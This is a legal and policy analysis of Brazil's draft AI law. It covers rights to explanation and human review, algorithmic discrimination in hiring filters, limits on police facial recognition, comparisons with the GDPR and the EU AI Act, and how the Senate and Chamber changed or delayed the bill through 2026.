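Suppose a retailer's hiring filter scores postcodes, among other things. It passes 60% of applicants from district A and 30% of those from district B. The retailer never asks about race, but 20% of the applicants from A are Black and 80% of those from B are. If 1,000 people apply from each district, all the others are white, and race makes no difference within a district, the results are:

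| Applicants | Passed from A | Passed from B | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 120 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |
| White | 480 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

The postcode is therefore a partial substitute for race. This is a strong case of indirect discrimination unless the retailer can justify the criterion. A lawyer might also argue that it is direct discrimination, since the definition lists geographic origin, but "origin" more naturally means where people come from than where they live now.

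The retailer might reply that employees who live nearby stay longer. It would need data to show this, and the argument would fail if both districts were 40 minutes from the shop. If travel time matters, the retailer could score it directly and drop the postcode. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the least harmful effective criterion, but a court could reasonably doubt a justification when an alternative is this obvious. The draft also doesn't set a ratio between pass rates at which discrimination begins. The filter may have learned from the decisions of past recruiters who rarely hired from B, in which case its accuracy at predicting their choices would not justify using it.

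A rejected applicant from B could learn from an Article 8 explanation that her postcode counted against her. She could contest the result because it was based on her neighbours' characteristics, and a recruiter might then read her CV and invite her to an interview. But the filter would keep rejecting other people from B.

### A right to correction with no procedure

If a retailer's filter discriminates by using applicants' postcodes, someone has to change the filter to stop it. Article 5(V) lists the correction of discriminatory bias as a right, but Article 12 contains no procedure for requesting it. An applicant can demand an explanation but has no equivalent way to demand that the retailer remove the postcode.

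The draft law relies instead on governance duties to prevent discrimination. Article 19 requires suppliers and operators of all systems to manage data in ways that reduce and prevent discriminatory bias. For high-risk systems, including hiring filters, Article 20 also requires automatic logs that can reveal discriminatory potential, checks for groups that are poorly represented in the data, measures to correct structural social bias, and an inclusive development team. These duties could fix the filter for everybody, which an individual request might not. But they work only if the retailer looks for the problem, or if the authority or a collective lawsuit forces it to look.

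Looking for it also requires data on race. The retailer in the example knows its pass rates by district but can't calculate the 54% and 36% without learning or estimating applicants' race. The LGPD treats race as sensitive data, and the draft's bias provisions don't explain how a company should collect it for this purpose.

### Facial recognition in policing

The sharpest dispute over discrimination concerned facial recognition in public security. In June 2022, before the commission began to publish its conclusions, it received an open letter from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), which called for a total ban on this use.

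Article 15 of the commission's draft allows police to use continuous remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it in connection with an individual criminal case. The permitted purposes are prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, finding victims or missing people, and responding to crimes in progress. The federal law would also have to require an official to review each match before anyone acted on it.

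Azevedo and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was still too permissive. They cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial facial analysis systems were less accurate for Black people and women than for white men. In the 2021 figures Azevedo and colleagues used, 56% of Brazilians identified as Black or mixed-race, so the less accurate results could affect most of the population. They also cited a police trial in Wales in which more than 90% of nearly 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. They argued that training and human supervision would not remove the technology's potential to discriminate.

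The evidence for a risk of false stops is stronger than the evidence for any precise claim about racial error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software could classify faces by gender, not whether it could match them to a list of suspects, and the products they tested are now old. The Welsh figure doesn't break errors down by race, and a system can produce mostly false alerts even if it rarely errs. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and wrongly match one innocent person in every 1,000. Police would receive about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. If the error rate were higher for one racial group, its members would face a disproportionate share of the false stops.

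Article 21 bars public bodies that use biometric systems from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. The rule guards against racial profiling, but it could also make racial differences in error rates harder to measure, because police might be unable to record how often their cameras misidentify Black people.

Azevedo and colleagues also objected on legal grounds that requiring a judge's prior authorisation to identify a crime in progress makes little sense, because police can arrest someone in the act without a warrant. They added that cameras must watch everyone to find one suspect, which could deter people from joining protests.

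Mendes had given the commission's answer at the approval meeting in December 2022, after the open letter but before the technical note. She said real-time facial recognition in policing would depend on a federal law with numerous requirements. This answer was better than the coalition acknowledged, because Article 15 would work as a moratorium on live identification in public places until Congress passed such a law. But it wouldn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the coalition also wanted to ban, and a future Congress could write a permissive law.

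The Senate text moved away from this approach by listing exceptions in the bill itself. According to Transparência Brasil, these exceptions cover every current use of the technology in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, nevertheless called the Senate's version "too restrictive". A separate bill to regulate facial recognition cameras was on the agenda for a plenary vote in July 2026 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*, 2026).

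## Why the rights orientation stood out, and what legislators kept

When the jurists started work in 2022, they had two obvious models. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Chamber of Deputies had passed Bill 21/2020 that September. Neither listed rights that affected people could claim, so the draft's second chapter, which did, looked unusual beside them.

### Principles without a procedure

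Bill 21/2020 has ten articles. According to *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), an opinion by the senator who steered the AI bills through the Senate, they define AI and set out an objective, foundations, principles and guidelines for public authorities. The bill leaves detailed rules to sectoral regulators.

The bill worded its transparency principle as a right to be informed in some cases, such as when someone is talking to a chatbot. But it set no deadline or procedure, and it offered nothing to people who wanted an outcome changed. Marina could have cited the principles in court, but the bill didn't specify any request she could make to her bank.

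An older Senate bill, Bill 5.051/2019, was stricter on one point. It would have limited AI systems to assisting human decision-making and held the system's supervisor liable for damage. That rule would have bound whoever runs the system, but it would not have given individuals a review on request.

Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, recall that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law limited to principles, with no mechanism for regulating by risk. The jurists' draft departed from Bill 21/2020 by adding individual rights as well as binding duties graded by risk.

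### What European law already offered

The 2021 AI Act proposal required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep documentation and design for human oversight. It addressed people affected by AI mainly in Article 52, which required notices for chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. It gave them no right to an explanation, to contest an outcome or to complain to a regulator. The EU's data protection authorities criticised this gap in a joint opinion in June 2021.

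The proposal, however, was meant to work alongside other law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Other articles require meaningful information about the logic involved.

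In 2022, a European borrower refused by a fully automated system could demand a human reviewer, while a Brazilian one could not, because of the 2019 veto. A fair comparison sets the draft and the LGPD together against the proposal and the GDPR together. The draft still looks distinctive on that comparison, but less so. Its additions were coverage of partly automated decisions and of people whose personal data nobody had processed.

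The final AI Act of 2024 narrowed the difference again. Its Article 86 gives a right to an explanation if all of these conditions hold:

- the organisation using the system takes a decision on the basis of its output;
- the system is on the Act's main list of high-risk uses (Annex III), critical infrastructure excepted;
- the decision has legal effects or similarly significantly affects the person;
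- the person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse;
- no other EU law already provides the right.

The person can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it doesn't require full automation. It is much narrower than Article 8 of the Brazilian draft, which sets none of these conditions. Article 86 also gives no right to contest the decision or have a human review it.

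The European Parliament proposed a right to explanation in June 2023, six months after the jurists delivered their draft. The jurists therefore could not have copied Article 86, though the timing doesn't show that Brazil influenced Europe.

### Risk-based regulation with a rights-based design

In the justification included in Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the official print of the bill, Pacheco described the bill as combining risk-based regulation with a rights-based regulatory design. What a company must do before anyone complains depends on risk, while the rights determine what a person can demand from it.

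The retailer with the postcode filter, for example, must assess the filter's impact even if no applicant objects. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation regardless of what the assessment found.

Two members of the commission explained the relation between rights and risk differently. Mendes presented the rights as a separate pillar that applies at every level of risk. Bruno Bioni, who co-directs the research and training organisation Data Privacy Brasil, gave risk a larger role. In a 2023 study that Zanatta and Rielli quote, Bioni and colleagues wrote that risk should calibrate "the intensity of obligations, rights, and duties". The Senate later tied rights to risk categories, which conflicts with the design Mendes described but may be consistent with Bioni's idea of calibration.

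Commission members can be expected to defend their own work, but outsiders assessed the bill too. FIEMG (2025), a study by the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, also classed the bill's model as rights-based, although the federation's members would bear the costs. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) put more weight on what happens before anyone claims a right. It argued that without active responsibility for transparency and diversity from the design stage, AI would perpetuate structural discrimination.

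ITS Rio (2024), a technical note from a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, proposed restructuring the law around competition, risk control and support for innovation, with no separate heading for individual rights. It also criticised the text for not addressing job creation or excessive market concentration. This is a reasonable criticism of the bill's priorities, but a more competitive market for AI models would do little for someone who has been refused a loan.

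### The objection to universal rights

CIPL's objection to explaining every application has a stronger version based on fixed costs. A small firm with a harmless recommendation tool might receive three requests a year, but it would still need a procedure for answering on time and someone who could explain the tool. A bank can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up. According to Gomes, Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, warned more broadly in its review of the AI bills that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

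The other half of the objection is that the new law would duplicate duties in the LGPD. A bank that refuses loans automatically would owe explanations under both laws.

The commission's threshold of legal effects or significant impact addresses the cost objection to contestation and human review, but not to explanation. The argument that the draft duplicates the LGPD is also only partly right, since the LGPD covers neither partly automated decisions nor policing. Legislators could have met the valid part of the objection with a small amendment to Article 8, but they made a larger change.

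### What the Senate text changed

The Senate text divides the six rights in two. Article 5 gives three of them to people and groups affected by any AI system, regardless of risk. Article 6 gives the other three only to those affected by high-risk systems. Zanatta and Rielli set out the provisions as they stood when the Senate's AI committee sent the text to the plenary, five days before the vote:

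| Right | The jurists' draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everyone | Everyone, except for systems used only for cybersecurity or cyber defence |
| Privacy and data protection | Everyone | Everyone |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Everyone | Everyone |
| Explanation | Everyone | High-risk systems only, subject to trade secrets |
| Contestation and review | Relevant legal effects or significant impact | High-risk systems only |
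| Human review | Relevant legal effects or significant impact, unless provably impossible | High-risk systems only, considering context, risks and the state of the art |

The senators made this change in stages. An earlier opinion from the same year, Senado Federal (2024), still referred to the rights of people affected by AI that "produces relevant legal effects or is high-risk". Someone could then qualify through either the effect on them or the system's category, but by December only the category remained. In *Complementação de Voto*, the last opinion before the vote, Gomes (2024) describes Article 6 as covering high-risk systems. He says that partly accepted amendments by senators Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira changed that article and the law's scope.

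The Senate text also defines "relevant legal effects", which the jurists had left open, as negative legal consequences that affect fundamental rights and freedoms. The definition would have settled many disputes under the jurists' draft, but it is an odd addition to the Senate text, where the phrase no longer decides who gets the stronger rights.

The Senate text also changed the wording of individual rights. It replaced the draft's deadline for explanations with a "reasonable" time and left the details to the authority. It includes the disputed exception for trade secrets that banks and industry groups had asked for. It also provides for all three stronger rights in light of the state of the art, although companies must always take effective and proportionate measures. A lender whose model nobody can fully explain would probably rely on the state-of-the-art clause.

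The Senate text also narrows the definition of indirect discrimination, which is a less visible loss. It drops the draft's test of a reasonable and legitimate justification, so a neutral criterion that disadvantages a group now counts as discriminatory only if the criterion itself is abusive or unlawful. The retailer could therefore argue that a rejected applicant must show both the gap in pass rates and why using postcodes is abusive.

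The Senate text improved on the draft in some ways. It names groups as well as individuals, which may help associations that sue over a pattern of outcomes. It also requires standardised icons for information about the basic rights, whereas the draft would have let each company design its own.

### Who loses the stronger rights

Marina's rights under the AI law to an explanation, to contest the refusal and to human review now depend on the high-risk list, which also changed. The jurists' version included credit rating, but the twelve uses that Zanatta and Rielli list do not, so she could lose those rights. The list does cover systems that determine access to essential private services, and her lawyer could argue that a bank loan is one. If that argument failed, she would have to fall back on Article 20 of the LGPD. The EU's AI law lists credit scoring as high-risk, so it would protect a borrower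 better on this point.

The loss is clearer for social media users. An earlier version listed systems used by internet applications as high-risk, and Gomes removed them from the list in December 2024. He called the category excessively generic and said the law must never be used to restrict freedom of expression. But people whose accounts are suspended by mistake also have an interest in free expression, and the draft would have let them demand an explanation.

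Job applicants keep all six rights, because recruitment is still high-risk. App drivers probably do too, since the same item covers worker management and access to self-employment. Gomes rejected amendments by senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho that would have guaranteed human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary punishments, but employees have similar protection because the high-risk list includes decisions to end employment contracts.

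Even for listed purposes, companies have new ways to argue that a system falls outside Article 6. Student selection is high-risk only if the AI system is a determining factor, so a university could argue that its admissions staff make the decision and treat the score as advice. This resembles the loophole in the LGPD that the jurists had tried to close by covering recommendations and predictions.

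The draft required companies to carry out a preliminary assessment to work out their system's risk level. Gomes explained that the Senate text makes this assessment a matter of good practice. The change matters because the risk level now determines whether a person can demand an explanation. A university could refuse to explain a rejection to a student on the grounds that its system isn't high-risk, and the student might have no assessment to check.

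The best answer to these criticisms is that the list can grow. Gomes insisted that it stay open so that regulators could add uses the law had not foreseen, though they must justify each addition. Regulators could therefore restore credit rating without going back to Congress, but lenders would press them not to.

Gomes rejected an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus that would have narrowed Article 6 further by making the stronger rights subject to trade secrets, good faith, reasonableness, technical feasibility, context and usefulness. Companies could have used these conditions to contest almost any request.

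### How people judged the compromise

Zanatta and Rielli welcomed the result "very positively" and wrote that the legislation still protected fundamental rights. They had a stake in it because their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had contributed to the jurists' draft. But their support wasn't automatic. In late November, the organisation had publicly criticised the Senate after Gomes removed worker protections at the request of the industry confederation CNI.

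Paula Guedes of Direitos na Rede was less enthusiastic, saying in Brasil de Fato (2024) that the text guaranteed a minimum. Another article in Brasil de Fato, written while senators were still negotiating, warned that rules that applied only to some would have little effect. It blamed the committee's delay on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and on resistance from the right.

Gomes told the committee that the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP and Direitos na Rede all supported the report. Support from both banks and digital rights groups might mean that the text is a good compromise, or that each side got what it cared about most. The banks had an obvious reason to be satisfied, since credit rating was off the list.

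### In the Chamber of Deputies

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. A special committee of 33 deputies took it up, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The organisation also sent the committee proposed changes to the bill in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

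Ribeiro and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then agreed that Ribeiro would deliver his report on 19 May 2026 and the plenary would vote on 27 May (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026). Neither happened, and the law firm attributes the delays to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. In December 2025 the government had also sent Congress a companion bill to set up the supervisory system, with the ANPD as coordinator.

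On 9 June, Motta said that the text was still being written and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Because the bill began in the Senate, if the Chamber amends it, the senators can only choose between the amendments and their own wording. A universal right to explanation could therefore return to this bill only if the deputies put it back.

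By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. By early December, after the elections, there was still no sign of a vote.

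Civil society groups, worried about what Ribeiro's report will contain, asked him in Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* to publish it with enough time for analysis. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reported on 27 November that he had defended more flexible AI rules and had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. In the same article, the director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accused him of hollowing out AI regulation. The article is mainly about a separate competition bill and doesn't identify any right he plans to cut. But the critics have some grounds for concern, because he had earlier complained that the Senate's rules on facial recognition were too restrictive.

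Parts of the rights chapter may take effect through other measures. The consumer bill that a Chamber committee approved in June would require human review and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese. A Federal Council of Medicine resolution took effect on 26 August 2026. TozziniFreire reports that it leaves final decisions on diagnoses and treatments to physicians and bars AI systems from communicating them directly to patients. This already gives patients something like the human decision that the jurists wanted for dangerous cases. People who are refused a loan still have only the LGPD to rely on.
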